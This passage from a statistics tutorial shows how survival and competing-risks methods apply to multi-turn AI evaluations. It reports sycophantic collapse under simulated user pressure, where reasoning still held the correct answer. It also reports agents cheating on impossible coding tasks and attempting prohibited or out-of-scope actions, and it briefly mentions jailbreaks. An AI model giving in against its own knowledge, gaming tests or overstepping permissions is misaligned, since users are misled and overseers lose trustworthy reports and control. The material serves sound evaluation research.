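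Discarding the censored conversation would give a survival rate of 4 out of 9, or 44.4%, at turn 5, and counting it as a pass would give 5 out of 10, or 50%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 46.7% lies between the two. Each conversation starts with a tenth of the total weight, and when the censored one drops out, the method in effect divides its tenth equally among the six still running. Each of the six then has a weight of 11.67%, and the four that reach the end add up to 46.7%.

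This is reasonable if the lost conversation would have gone much like the other six, which is likely after a server fault. The method's first assumption, according to *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021), is that censored cases have the same later risk as those that remain under observation. A user who leaves because the replies are getting worse would violate this assumption.

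A recording can also stop in the middle of a turn. Suresh and colleagues warn that counting partly observed intervals as survived can bias the hazard estimate downward when many cases are censored. For transcripts, the simplest rule is to add a row only if the model replied and the judge labelled the reply. If the log ends with an unanswered fourth user message, the last row is for turn 3.

Dividing failures by the number at risk may look like a rough shortcut, but it is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. A conversation that fails at turn 3 has probability (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3). One that is cut off after turn 3 has probability (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)). When these probabilities are multiplied over all conversations, the factors that belong to turn t are

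h(t)^d(t) × (1 − h(t))^(n(t) − d(t))

This has the same form as the probability of getting d(t) heads in n(t) independent coin tosses, and it is largest when h(t) = d(t)/n(t). Suresh and colleagues stress that, despite this resemblance, it does not assume that the turns of a conversation are independent.

### How the SPINE study worked

The sycophancy study by Tang and colleagues suits this calculation because its benchmark, SPINE (Sustained Pressure-INduced Erosion), ended a conversation only when the model collapsed or the conversation reached turn 25, so no conversation was censored early. The published collapse rates at turns 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 are therefore points on the cumulative failure curve, and a reader can work out the number at risk from them.

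Tang and colleagues ran the 100 questions about false beliefs and the 100 requests for advice that take a stereotype for granted on seven models. Each question or request had a written false premise and a correct position to compare replies against. The models were the four commercial ones in the previous section's table and three versions of Olmo 3 7B: one with no chat training, one with instruction training and one trained to reason before answering.

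At each turn the model answered, and the judge scored that reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. If the model had not collapsed, a simulated user chose one of 24 tactics and wrote a one-sentence challenge. Of these, 23 were fallacies that appeal to credibility, logic or emotion, and the last was plain disagreement. Its instructions were to believe the premise sincerely, never concede or pretend to agree, and make a new argument every time. The simulated user could read the model's replies but not the model's scores or private reasoning.

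In one conversation, the user believed that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal electromagnetically. It still fully held that position at turn 9, when the user played on the meaning of a word, but gave in at turn 12 after the user simply disagreed.

Claude Sonnet 5 was both the simulated user and the judge. The person who checked its verdicts on false beliefs also labelled 50 turns on stereotypes, and agreed with the judge on 88% of the 100 turns in total. Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Half of the turns in this sample were collapses, but collapses are a small minority of all turns, so 88% is not an estimate of the judge's overall accuracy.

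Agreement on single turns can be much worse. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, planned to measure how replies deteriorate from turn to turn. Clinicians' labels for individual turns had a kappa of about 0.03, compared with 0.64 for the final turn of the same conversations, and the study withdrew the measure. A hazard computed from the turn-by-turn labels would mostly have measured disagreement between clinicians.

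### Hazards from the published table

Tang and colleagues published collapse rates only every five turns, so the finest hazard that a reader can recover is for a block of five turns. This block hazard is the share of conversations at risk at the start of the block that fail at some point within it:

block hazard = (F(end) − F(start)) / (1 − F(start))

where F(start) is the share that had failed before the block began. For Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on the stereotype questions, the calculation gives the following.

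| Turns | Sonnet 5: at risk | Failures | Block hazard | Terra: at risk | Failures | Block hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 9 | 9.0% | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 6–10 | 91 | 6 | 6.6% | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| 11–15 | 85 | 3 | 3.5% | 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 16–20 | 82 | 2 | 2.4% | 88 | 6 | 6.8% |
| 21–25 | 80 | 1 | 1.3% | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |

Claude and Terra finish with nearly equal pass rates, 79% and 80%, but their failures are distributed differently. Claude's hazard is highest at the start and falls in every later block, while Terra has no failures in the first five turns and then fails in a tenth of conversations over the next five. Terra is clearly the better choice for a product whose conversations rarely exceed five turns. In conversations that last beyond turn 10, Terra's remaining risk is if anything slightly higher, with 10 failures among 90 conversations against 6 among 85 for Claude.

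The questions about false beliefs produced many more collapses. Each cell below gives failures over the number at risk.

| Turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 51/100 = 51% | 50/100 = 50% | 42/100 = 42% | 25/100 = 25% |
| 6–10 | 42/49 = 86% | 26/50 = 52% | 20/58 = 34% | 20/75 = 27% |
| 11–15 | 3/7 = 43% | 9/24 = 38% | 8/38 = 21% | 8/55 = 15% |
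| 16–20 | 1/4 = 25% | 5/15 = 33% | 2/30 = 7% | 5/47 = 11% |
| 21–25 | 0/3 = 0% | 2/10 = 20% | 2/28 = 7% | 7/42 = 17% |

Gemini and DeepSeek have failed in about the same share of conversations after five turns, but by turn 10 Gemini has failed in 93% and DeepSeek in 76%. The first five-turn block is not quite comparable with the later ones because turn 1 is the opening question, which leaves only four turns with pressure. Leaving out the conversations that were wrong at turn 1 and converting to an average hazard per turn, 1 − (1 − block hazard)^(1/number of turns), makes the blocks comparable. DeepSeek's hazard is then about 14% per turn both in turns 2 to 5 and in turns 6 to 10. Gemini's rises from 15% to 32%, which a five-turn test could not have shown.

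The same correction matters for Terra. Its cumulative collapse rate rises from 25% to 45%, 53%, 58% and 65%, but its block hazards mostly fall. Per turn of pressure, the hazards are about 6.5%, 6.0%, 3.1%, 2.2% and 3.6%. The risk is therefore slightly lower in the second block than in the first, although the table shows it slightly higher. The overall decline may come from pooling easy and hard questions.

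A model can have a low hazard because it repeats itself. The Olmo version without chat training collapsed in only 8 of 100 stereotype conversations, fewer than any other model. Tang and colleagues found that it often gave the same reply whatever the user wrote, and a repeated reply that contains the correct position counts as holding firm. They therefore excluded this model from further analyses.

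### What changes when the user changes

The hazard depends on the user as well as the model. Tang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek and the 100 false beliefs, changing one feature of the simulated user at a time. The last column gives the share of conversations still intact after turn 5 that had collapsed by turn 25.

| Simulated user | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Hazard over turns 6–25 |
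|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, 24 tactics | 50% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (a weaker model), 24 tactics | 46% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 4 tactics | 33% | 81% | 72% |
| Fixed scripts from SYCON Bench | 20% | not run | not run |

The fixed scripts, written before the conversation began, produced a 20% collapse rate at turn 5, compared with 50% for the adaptive user. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because DeepSeek was already wrong at turn 1, before any pressure, in 8 conversations in the main run. If the same was true with the scripts, they changed the model's position in about 12 of 92 conversations, compared with 42 for the adaptive user.

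The second and third rows change order between turns 5 and 25. At turn 5, limiting the user's tactics seems to weaken it far more than replacing it with a less capable model, but by turn 25 the less capable model is the weaker user. This may be because a few tactics work slowly but keep working, while a weaker model runs out of good new arguments, though Tang and colleagues did not test this. A failure curve applies only to the kind of user that produced it, and a five-turn comparison of two simulated users may not hold at 25 turns.

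The judge's score fell from one turn to the next after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 26% of appeals to credibility, 22% of plain disagreements and 20% of appeals to logic. On false beliefs, it fell after 114 of 142 appeals to pity. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering, so these figures don't show that emotion caused the drops.

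Tang and colleagues also examined the private reasoning of the four models that expose it, at least in part. They used another model, Claude Fable 5, to check whether the correct position still appeared in that reasoning at the turn of collapse. On false beliefs, it did in 83% of the collapses examined for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 65% for the reasoning version of Olmo and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. On stereotypes, it did in 65% to 89%, depending on the model. In the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the note never appeared in the reply.

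Tang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly give in to please the user and not because they have lost the correct answer. The evidence that they still have the answer is stronger than the evidence that they are trying to please the user. By the time of a collapse, the model has usually stated the correct answer several times, so the answer may appear in its reasoning only because it is in the transcript. Written reasoning also may not reliably show what produced the reply. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 covers only 52 of its 74 collapses, because the model did not produce reasoning at every turn. The finding means that a collapse on the failure curve marks the turn at which the model stopped defending the correct answer to the user, though it may still have been able to state it.

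### How uncertain the late turns are

The last block hazards above are less certain than they look in a table because they rest on few conversations. In turns 21 to 25 on false beliefs, Terra failed in 7 of the 42 conversations still at risk. That result would not be surprising if Terra's true hazard were as low as 10% or as high as 25%.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data. For a proportion, Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software package for comparing model evaluations, offers two standard choices, the Wilson interval and the usually wider Clopper-Pearson interval. The 95% Wilson interval contains every hazard p for which the observed share d/n lies within 1.96 standard errors:

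|d/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Terra's five blocks, it gives the following.

| Turns | At risk | Failures | Block hazard | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100 | 25 | 25% | 18% to 34% |
| 6–10 | 75 | 20 | 27% | 18% to 38% |
| 11–15 | 55 | 8 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| 16–20 | 47 | 5 | 11% | 5% to 23% |
| 21–25 | 42 | 7 | 17% | 8% to 31% |

The rise from 11% to 17% at the end could easily be due to chance. Gemini's last blocks are nearly uninformative, since one failure among 4 conversations gives an interval of 5% to 70%, and none among 3 gives 0% to 56%. The simpler textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, is unsuitable for late turns because it would put Gemini's last hazard at 0% with no uncertainty.

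The survival curve needs its own interval, because it combines the uncertainty of all the hazards before it. D'Arrigo and colleagues give the standard formula, named after the statistician Major Greenwood:

variance of S(t) = S(t)² × the sum, over turns u up to t, of d(u) / (n(u) × (n(u) − d(u)))

In the ten-conversation example, the sum at turn 5 is 0.126, so the standard error is 0.467 × √0.126, or about 17 percentage points. The interval around 46.7% runs from about 14% to 79%, so ten conversations are far too few for a useful estimate of the model's survival. For Terra, with 100 conversations and no early censoring, survival at turn 25 is 35%, with an interval of about 26% to 44%. This estimate is much more precise than the last hazard because all 100 conversations contribute to it.

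Narrower confidence intervals for late-turn hazards require many more conversations at the start. Having 100 conversations at risk at turn 11 means starting with 100/S(10). For Gemini on false beliefs, where only 7% survived turn 10, that is more than 1,400 conversations. Grouping turns into blocks requires fewer conversations and loses only the detail within each block, but the researcher should choose the blocks before seeing the results.

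### Resampling by scenario

The Wilson interval and Greenwood's formula both assume that conversations are independent, but researchers often run the same scenario several times or write several versions of it, and those conversations tend to fail together. Suppose 100 conversations consist of 20 scenarios with five runs each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the formulas give, so the 100 conversations provide about as much precision as 33 independent ones. In the marshmallow test, some agents saw a summary of what the other agents had just done, so those runs were not independent either.

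The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws as many scenarios as the original test had, with replacement, and keeps every conversation from each one. The researcher then recomputes the curve from this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. At each turn, the middle 95% of the recomputed values form the interval.

Resampling has to keep conversations whole. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analysed 11,639 turns from 202 conversations and resampled the conversations, because drawing single turns would have destroyed the dependence between neighbouring turns and made the evidence seem stronger than it was. The choice of unit also affected the results of *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that compared 1,200 pairs of research ideas in 200 groups of six pairs. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but left the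 ranking of the models unchanged.

To compare two models, the researcher should use the same random draw of scenarios for both in each resample, as *Beyond Detection* (2026) did in a test of defences against social engineering. A scenario that is hard for both models then raises both curves together and largely cancels out of the difference. The SPINE results on stereotypes allow an even simpler paired test. By turn 5, Claude had collapsed on nine questions and Terra on none. If each of those failures had been equally likely to fall on either model, the chance of all nine falling on the same one would be 1 in 256. The early gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, unlike the one-point gap at turn 25.

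The bootstrap works poorly at late turns, when few conversations remain at risk. Only 3 of Gemini's conversations about false beliefs were at risk at turn 21, and none of them failed. About 5% of resamples would contain none of the 3, which leaves the hazard undefined. *Beyond Detection* omits such resamples, and it reports an undefined result instead of zero when the original data contain no eligible cases. The remaining resamples all give a hazard of zero, so the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval is better when a block has no failures.

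Resampling scenarios does not show how much a result would change if the same scenario ran again. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) notes that its intervals, which come from resampling conversations, do not cover this randomness. With one run per question, a researcher can't tell a question that always breaks the model from one that breaks it half the time. Tang and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek test on false beliefs at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The collapse rate ranged from 45% to 51% by turn 5 and from 91% to 93% by turn 25, with no consistent trend. This suggests that reruns shift the curve by a few points, although these runs also differed in temperature. Researchers who want a direct estimate can run each question several times and keep all its runs together when they resample.

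### Printing the number at risk

A survival curve is drawn with the same line thickness throughout, so readers can't see that its right-hand side is based on fewer cases. In *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research*, Morris, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) worried that readers put too much weight on late differences between curves, which are more likely to be due to chance. They asked 1,274 people, mostly statisticians and clinicians, to compare a standard plot with several alternatives. The clear favourite for showing the number of cases was a table under the plot that lists how many patients are at risk, censored and failed at regular times, which 83% found more useful than the standard version. For showing uncertainty, more than half ranked confidence intervals around the curves first.

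Of 50 trials that Morris and colleagues found in four leading medical journals from 2013, 47 printed the number at risk but only 5 showed an interval. A few lines of code can add either one to a chatbot plot.

Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026), in *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*, suggest ending the plot where fewer than about five patients remain at risk in any group. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) used a similar cut-off, plotting its results only up to the fifteenth pair of turns to leave out the noisiest averages; 83% of its dialogues were that length or shorter.

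For Gemini on false beliefs, the rule would end a plot of the hazard at turn 15, since only 4 conversations were at risk after that. The survival curve can continue to turn 25 because no conversation was censored before then, so the final estimate of 3% is still based on all 100 conversations, with an interval of 1% to 8.5%. If many had been censored, the survival curve would have become unreliable too.

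The number at risk also lets other researchers check the calculation. Readers can recover the SPINE hazards from cumulative rates alone because every conversation ended in a collapse or at turn 25. When users leave early, the same cumulative rate can come from many combinations of hazards and numbers at risk, so researchers have to report the number at risk at each turn. It is even better to publish the last turn observed in each conversation and whether the conversation ended in a failure, because readers can recompute the whole curve from those two values.

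## Conversations that end for another reason

Redrawing a survival curve from each conversation's last turn and a yes/no mark for failure requires assuming that it doesn't matter why the other conversations stopped. That assumption was safe in SPINE because the simulated user never left. Real users close the chat when they have what they wanted or lose patience, and some chatbots can end a conversation themselves. These are competing endings, meaning that once one happens, the model can no longer fail in that conversation. How researchers treat them can change a failure rate by a factor of two.

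### Stops that depend on how the conversation is going

A horizon does not bias the failure curve, because it comes at the same turn however the conversation is going. For agents, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) requires that, for a given task, the step at which observation stops be independent of the step at which the outcome would have become clear. A fixed limit on steps or computing power meets this condition, but a monitor that halts runs because they look likely to fail does not, since those runs would have failed more often than the rest. Statisticians call this kind of stopping informative censoring, because the stop carries information about the remaining risk.

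A chatbot that can end a chat causes the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as a last resort for when several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or for when the user asks Claude to end the chat. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that it is also the main way the company enforces its new rule against repeated abuse of its models. Apart from chats ended at the user's request, Claude therefore mostly ends chats in which the user kept pressing for something harmful or kept being abusive, and a safety failure was probably more likely in those chats than in others.

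How often models leave conversations when given the option depends on the model and on how researchers offer it. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) let three open-weight models leave users' real conversations with other chatbots, and the models left 0.28% to 32% of them. After correcting for false alarms and for the effect of another model's replies in the transcript, they estimate 0.06% to 7% in real use. For a failure curve, the reasons models leave matter as much as how often they leave. One model sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, made two small Qwen models refuse less often but leave more often. In a safety test of such models, the conversations that ended early would include many in which the jailbreak was working.

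Finishing a task can bias a curve in the opposite direction. If an agent completes its easy tasks by step 10, only the hard ones are still at risk at step 11, so the pooled hazard may rise although the agent has not changed. A context limit falls at a fixed number of tokens but at a turn that varies between conversations, because those with longer turns reach it in fewer turns.

### What 33% and 15% each answer

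Suppose that at every turn a conversation has a 2% chance of failing and a 10% chance of ending because the user leaves. Of 10,000 conversations, 200 fail at turn 1, 1,000 users leave and 8,800 conversations continue. At turn 2 the same percentages of 8,800 give 176 failures and 880 departures, and 7,744 continue. In general, the share that has failed by turn t is

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.88 + … + 0.02 × 0.88^(t − 1) = (0.02 / 0.12) × (1 − 0.88^t)

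| By turn | Failed | User left | Still running | Would have failed if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9% | 39.4% | 52.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 12.0% | 60.1% | 27.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 15.4% | 76.9% | 7.8% | 33.2% |

If the departures are marked as censored, the Kaplan-Meier method gives the last column. The hazard among conversations at risk is 2% at every turn, so the estimate for turn 20 is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, but only 15% of the conversations fail by then. The gap grows with length, because every conversation would eventually fail if nobody left, while with departures the total never exceeds 0.02/0.12, or 17%.

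*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) would call the 33% a risk "under elimination" of competing events and the 15% a risk "without elimination". The 33% is the relevant figure for someone who intends to stay for all 20 turns, or for a developer comparing how well two models hold up over a long conversation. A company that wants to know how many of next month's conversations will contain a failure needs the 15%, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence. The SPINE results are risks under elimination, like the 33%.

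The gap can be just as large in real data. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) reports on 755 patients with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. By age 40, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share with blood cancer was 47.8%, while the cumulative incidence was 31.8%. The estimates differed because 199 patients had died without the cancer, compared with 120 who developed it. In a second group of 305 women treated for breast cancer, only 25 died of other causes, and the two methods gave 18.6% and 17.6% at 15 years. *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events are at least as common as the event of interest, or when they exceed 10%, and logs of real chats will nearly always pass that threshold.

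Cumulative incidence can make one model look safer than another because more of its users leave early. Suppose a second model also has a 2% hazard, but its replies are so dull that 30% of users leave at each turn. By turn 20 it has failed in only 6.2% of conversations, against 15.4% for the first model, although each of its replies is just as risky. Young and colleagues would call this difference a total effect, which includes the effect of driving users away. They also define the risk of the competing event, here users leaving, as a separate quantity. If a developer publishes the departure curve next to the failure curve, readers can see where the apparent improvement came from.

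Medical statisticians call the hazard used so far the cause-specific hazard. Another measure, the subdistribution hazard, also keeps everyone who left without a failure in the denominator. In the worked example, the cause-specific hazard at turn 20 is 2%, but the subdistribution hazard is only 0.2%, because most of the users in its denominator have already left. A falling subdistribution hazard therefore doesn't mean that the model becomes safer for those who stay.

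### When the conversations that end were the risky ones

The 33% is correct only if the users who left would have faced the same 2% hazard as those who stayed. Suppose half of the conversations are calm, with a 1% chance of failure and a 5% chance of departure at each turn, and the other half are tense, with a 5% chance of failure and a 30% chance of departure. If nobody left, 41% of all conversations would fail within 20 turns. With departures, 13% do. The Kaplan-Meier estimate matches neither share. It is 25%, which is below 41% because most tense conversations end early and the method treats them as if they would have failed at the same rate as the mostly calm ones that remain.

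The researcher can't detect this from the data. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption that competing risks are independent "untestable and unjustifiable", since nobody observes when a patient who died of one cause would have died of another. Without that assumption, the data give only a wide range for the failure rate if nobody left. In the first example, 15% of conversations failed and 77% ended with a departure, so the share that would have failed by turn 20 if everyone had stayed could be between 15% and 92%. Running the model against a simulated user who never leaves measures this share directly, but only for that kind of user.

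Cumulative incidence doesn't have this weakness. It counts what happened, so it is correct whatever the users' reasons for leaving.

### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

If every conversation ends in a failure, in a competing ending or at the horizon, the cumulative incidence is just the number of failures divided by the number of conversations. An estimator becomes necessary when some recordings also stop for unrelated reasons, such as a server fault. The standard choice is the Aalen-Johansen estimator, which Coemans, Verbeke and colleagues (2022), in *Bias by censoring for competing events in survival analysis*, prefer to the Kaplan-Meier method whenever competing events occur. Satagopan and colleagues set it out in two steps:

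1. Calculate the share of conversations still running before each turn, treating failures and competing endings alike as endings.
2. Multiply that share by the failure hazard at the turn, d(t)/n(t), and add up the results over all turns so far.

In an example set of ten conversations of up to five turns, one fails at turn 1, a user leaves another at turn 2, and two fail at turn 3. A server fault then cuts off another. One fails at turn 4, one fails at turn 5, and the other three finish without failing.

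| Turn | At risk | Failures | Departures | Still running before the turn | Added to cumulative failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 60% | 12% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 48% | 12% |

The cumulative incidence of failure is 54%. The user who left accounts for another 10% of the weight, and the conversations that finished account for the remaining 36%. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treated the departure as censored would give 60%. Both methods divide the 10% weight of the conversation lost to the server fault among the five still running. The Kaplan-Meier method also redistributes the 10% for the user who left, as if that conversation had continued unobserved, while the Aalen-Johansen estimator keeps that weight assigned to the departure.

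### Unfinished is not the same as wrong

In tests of agents, the ending researchers most often misclassify is reaching the limit. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, gave ten versions of open-weight models 2,787 competition mathematics questions, ten times each, with a token cap. They treated right and wrong answers as competing endings and attempts that hit the cap as censored. On one question, the same model gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and a wrong one after 3,032 in another. In a third, it was still calculating at the cap of 4,096, so we don't know what it would have answered.

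A single failure rate hides whether models gave wrong answers or ran out of tokens or time. When the weaker models in the study did not succeed, they had mostly given a wrong answer, while the stronger ones, with one exception, more often ran out of tokens. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a test of command-line agents, where the weakest agents mostly ran out of time. Of the runs that timed out and were graded, 11.8% had already completed the task.

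*Benchmarks as Software* also excludes the runs that ended in crashes, provider interruptions and similar faults, about 27% of the total. This keeps the faults from counting against agents in the pass rate, but a failure curve can still use the steps before the fault. If an agent's own commands crashed the test environment, the stop also depended on how the run was going.

### A model for agents that may stop, finish or overstep

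Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies competing endings to agents that act outside their permissions. Bogdanov and colleagues had already estimated step-by-step hazards for agents, but their game could end in only one way before the horizon. In Bouke's model, an agent makes up to K attempts at a task. On each attempt, it completes the task within its permissions, stops safely by declaring the task impossible or asking a human, takes an out-of-scope action that has an effect, or continues. An out-of-scope attempt that the environment blocks counts as continuing.

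Write c(t), g(t) and e(t) for the chances of completion, safe stop and out-of-scope action at attempt t, among runs still going, and H(t) for their sum. If a monitor can end the run, H(t) also includes the chance that it does. The cumulative incidence of out-of-scope action within K attempts is

F(K) = the sum, over attempts t up to K, of e(t) × (1 − H(1)) × … × (1 − H(t − 1))

This is the Aalen-Johansen calculation with probabilities in place of counts. If the hazards are constant, it simplifies to

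F(K) = (e / H) × (1 − (1 − H)^K)

With unlimited attempts, F rises to e/H, the out-of-scope share of all endings. If the task is impossible, completion drops out of H, and only a safe stop or the monitor can end the run before the agent oversteps. For example, if e is 1% and g is 4%, an agent with an impossible task and no monitor will eventually overstep in 20% of runs. If it also never stops by itself, it will eventually overstep in all of them.

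Bouke shows with an example that the ratio of hazards is not enough to tell how often an agent will overstep in a given number of attempts. Suppose completion and out-of-scope action are equally likely at each attempt, and nothing else can end the run. If both hazards are 1%, the agent has overstepped in 9% of runs after ten attempts. If both are 10%, it has overstepped in 45%. With more attempts, both figures approach 50%, but the second does so much sooner. A report that the agent finishes as often as it oversteps is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

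The formula also gives the maximum number of attempts for a tolerable level of risk. With both hazards at 1%, the risk stays below 5% for at most five attempts. With both at 10%, even one attempt puts it above 5%. These limits hold only if the hazards stay constant and don't depend on the limit. Running several agents raises the risk further. If ten independent agents each have a 9% chance of overstepping, the chance that at least one does is just over 60%.

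The other part of the model splits the out-of-scope hazard into two factors:

e(t) = a(t) × b(t)

Here a(t) is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b(t) is the chance that such an attempt takes effect. An agent that attempts something out of scope 10% of the time in an environment that blocks nine out of ten such attempts has the same e as one that does so 1% of the time in an environment that blocks nothing. The first becomes ten times as dangerous if someone removes the blocks. The developer is responsible for a, which depends mostly on training and instructions, while whoever runs the environment is responsible for b, which depends mostly on isolation and access rights. Bouke warns that the two are not causally separate, because an agent's attempts depend on what the environment offers and has already blocked.

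Published results rarely allow the split. Bouke cites one study in which a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. ImpossibleBench uses coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, but in only 9% when it could flag the task for a human. The option may have led it to stop instead of cheating, or it may have changed how often it tried to cheat. The published rates can't distinguish between these explanations because the test didn't record stopping as a separate outcome.

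### What published evaluations record

Bouke checked 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations of agents from January 2025 to September 2026 for the quantities the model needs. Among the evaluations, 87 recorded an out-of-scope effect or a rule violation, 26 treated safe stopping as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. Another common gap was that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failing. The evaluations used 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. None reported every field needed to estimate the full model. The closest, a study of reasoning effort, released 840 runs and recorded attempted and completed violations separately, but had no outcome for stopping.

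The incident reports had similar gaps. Nine of the 22 were unclear about whether the agent could have completed its task within its permissions, and five didn't include whether the agent stopped. In 20 cases the environment let an out-of-scope effect through, but the reports don't give the number of attempts it blocked. The 20 cases are therefore weak evidence about b, because blocked attempts are seldom reported.

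The audit has one author, Bouke, who wrote the questions to fit the author's own model. A second, blind extraction agreed with the first on 77% of the answers about safe stopping in incident reports, but on only 55% of those about whether the task was possible. For a sample of 30 evaluations, agreement was 90% on whether the evaluation recorded an out-of-scope outcome and 50% on what counted as an attempt. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against the original documents, and about a fifth of the first answers changed. The other 52 were coded only once. Bouke read 67 of the 102 evaluations in full. Where an evaluation didn't mention a distinction between running out and failing, the audit counted the distinction as missing.

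Some of the counts are therefore uncertain, but the broad finding probably holds. If every partial or undetermined answer had counted in the evaluations' favour, the number that treat safe stopping as an outcome would rise from 26 to 38, and the number with both outcomes from 20 to 27, still about a quarter. A fairer objection is that many of these evaluations were designed to measure something else. A test of whether a model can break out of a sandbox doesn't particularly need to record polite refusals to try. The gaps limit what others can calculate from the results, but they are not always faults in the tests.

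### What a log should contain

Bouke's proposed record has one row per attempt, and most of it carries over to chatbots with one row per turn.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The run, scenario, model and agent, and any group of runs that share a task |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task within its permissions |
| Limit | The number of attempts or turns allowed, and whether the agent knows it |
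| Position | The number of the attempt or turn, in a unit chosen beforehand |
| Event | Completion, safe stop, out-of-scope effect, blocked attempt, monitor stop, another ending, or none |
| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope attempt succeeded |
| Attempt to stop | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software let it |
| Monitor | Absent, watching only, or ended the run |
| Aftermath | Any detection, recovery or stop that followed an out-of-scope effect |
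| Censoring | Whether the run reached the limit without ending |
| Source | Where to find the raw transcript |

Attempts to stop need their own field because an agent's stop command may fail, as one of the 22 reports describes. With only an event field, that agent would look the same as one that never tried to stop.

The event field in chat logs needs a few more values: the user got what they wanted, the user gave up, the model ended the chat, the conversation reached the context limit, or a fault cut it off. The first two are hard to tell apart because most people stop typing in either case. Researchers can set a rule in advance, such as counting a day of silence as a departure, and record the reason as unknown unless the last message makes it clear. They should also link related conversations. After Claude ends a chat, Anthropic lets the user start a new one at once or edit an earlier message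 and continue from there. Without a link, the log would show one conversation that ended safely and another that began calmly, even though the same user was still pressing for the same thing.

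## Choosing a number that summarises the curve

A 20-turn test gives 20 points on a curve, but a leaderboard or a release decision usually needs a single number. Researchers use at least nine summaries of when and how often models fail, and the choice of summary can change which model ranks best.

Suppose a developer runs three models through ten conversations each, with a horizon of ten turns. Model A fails in three conversations, at turns 1, 1 and 2. Model B fails in four, at turns 7, 8, 9 and 10. Model C fails in all ten, always at turn 9.

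| Summary | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate at turn 10 | 70% | 60% | 0% | A |
| Pass rate at turn 5 | 70% | 100% | 100% | B and C |
| Median time to failure | none | none | 9 | unclear |
| Mean failure turn, failures only | 1.3 | 8.5 | 9.0 | C |
| Restricted mean time to failure | 7.4 | 9.4 | 9.0 | B |
| Turn of flip | 7.1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | B |
| Position-weighted consistency | 1.37 | 1.82 | 1.82 | B and C |
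| Half-life, in turns | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.9 | A |

The pass rate, the mean failure turn and the restricted mean each rank a different model first, although all three use the same 30 conversations. They differ in how much they penalise a failure at each turn and in how they treat conversations that never fail.

### Failure rate and median

The failure rate at a fixed turn, F(t), is easy to understand and has a simple confidence interval, but like any pass rate, it doesn't show when failures happen. For example, Model C's failure rate is 0% at turn 8 and 100% at turn 9.

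The median time to failure is the first turn by which at least half of the conversations have failed, or the smallest t for which S(t) ≤ 0.5. If fewer than half fail by the horizon, the median does not exist, so in the example only the model that always fails has one. In *SaFeR-Steer*, the base models' survival often fell below 50% within ten turns. The trained model in the earlier threshold table was still at 71% at turn 10, so the correct entry for its median is "not reached by turn 10".

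### Two ways to average the failure turn

The mean failure turn among failures is the average turn at which failed conversations failed. It ignores every conversation that did not fail, so it can get worse when a model improves. If the developer of model B fixes the failures at turns 9 and 10, only those at turns 7 and 8 remain, and the mean drops from 8.5 to 7.5.

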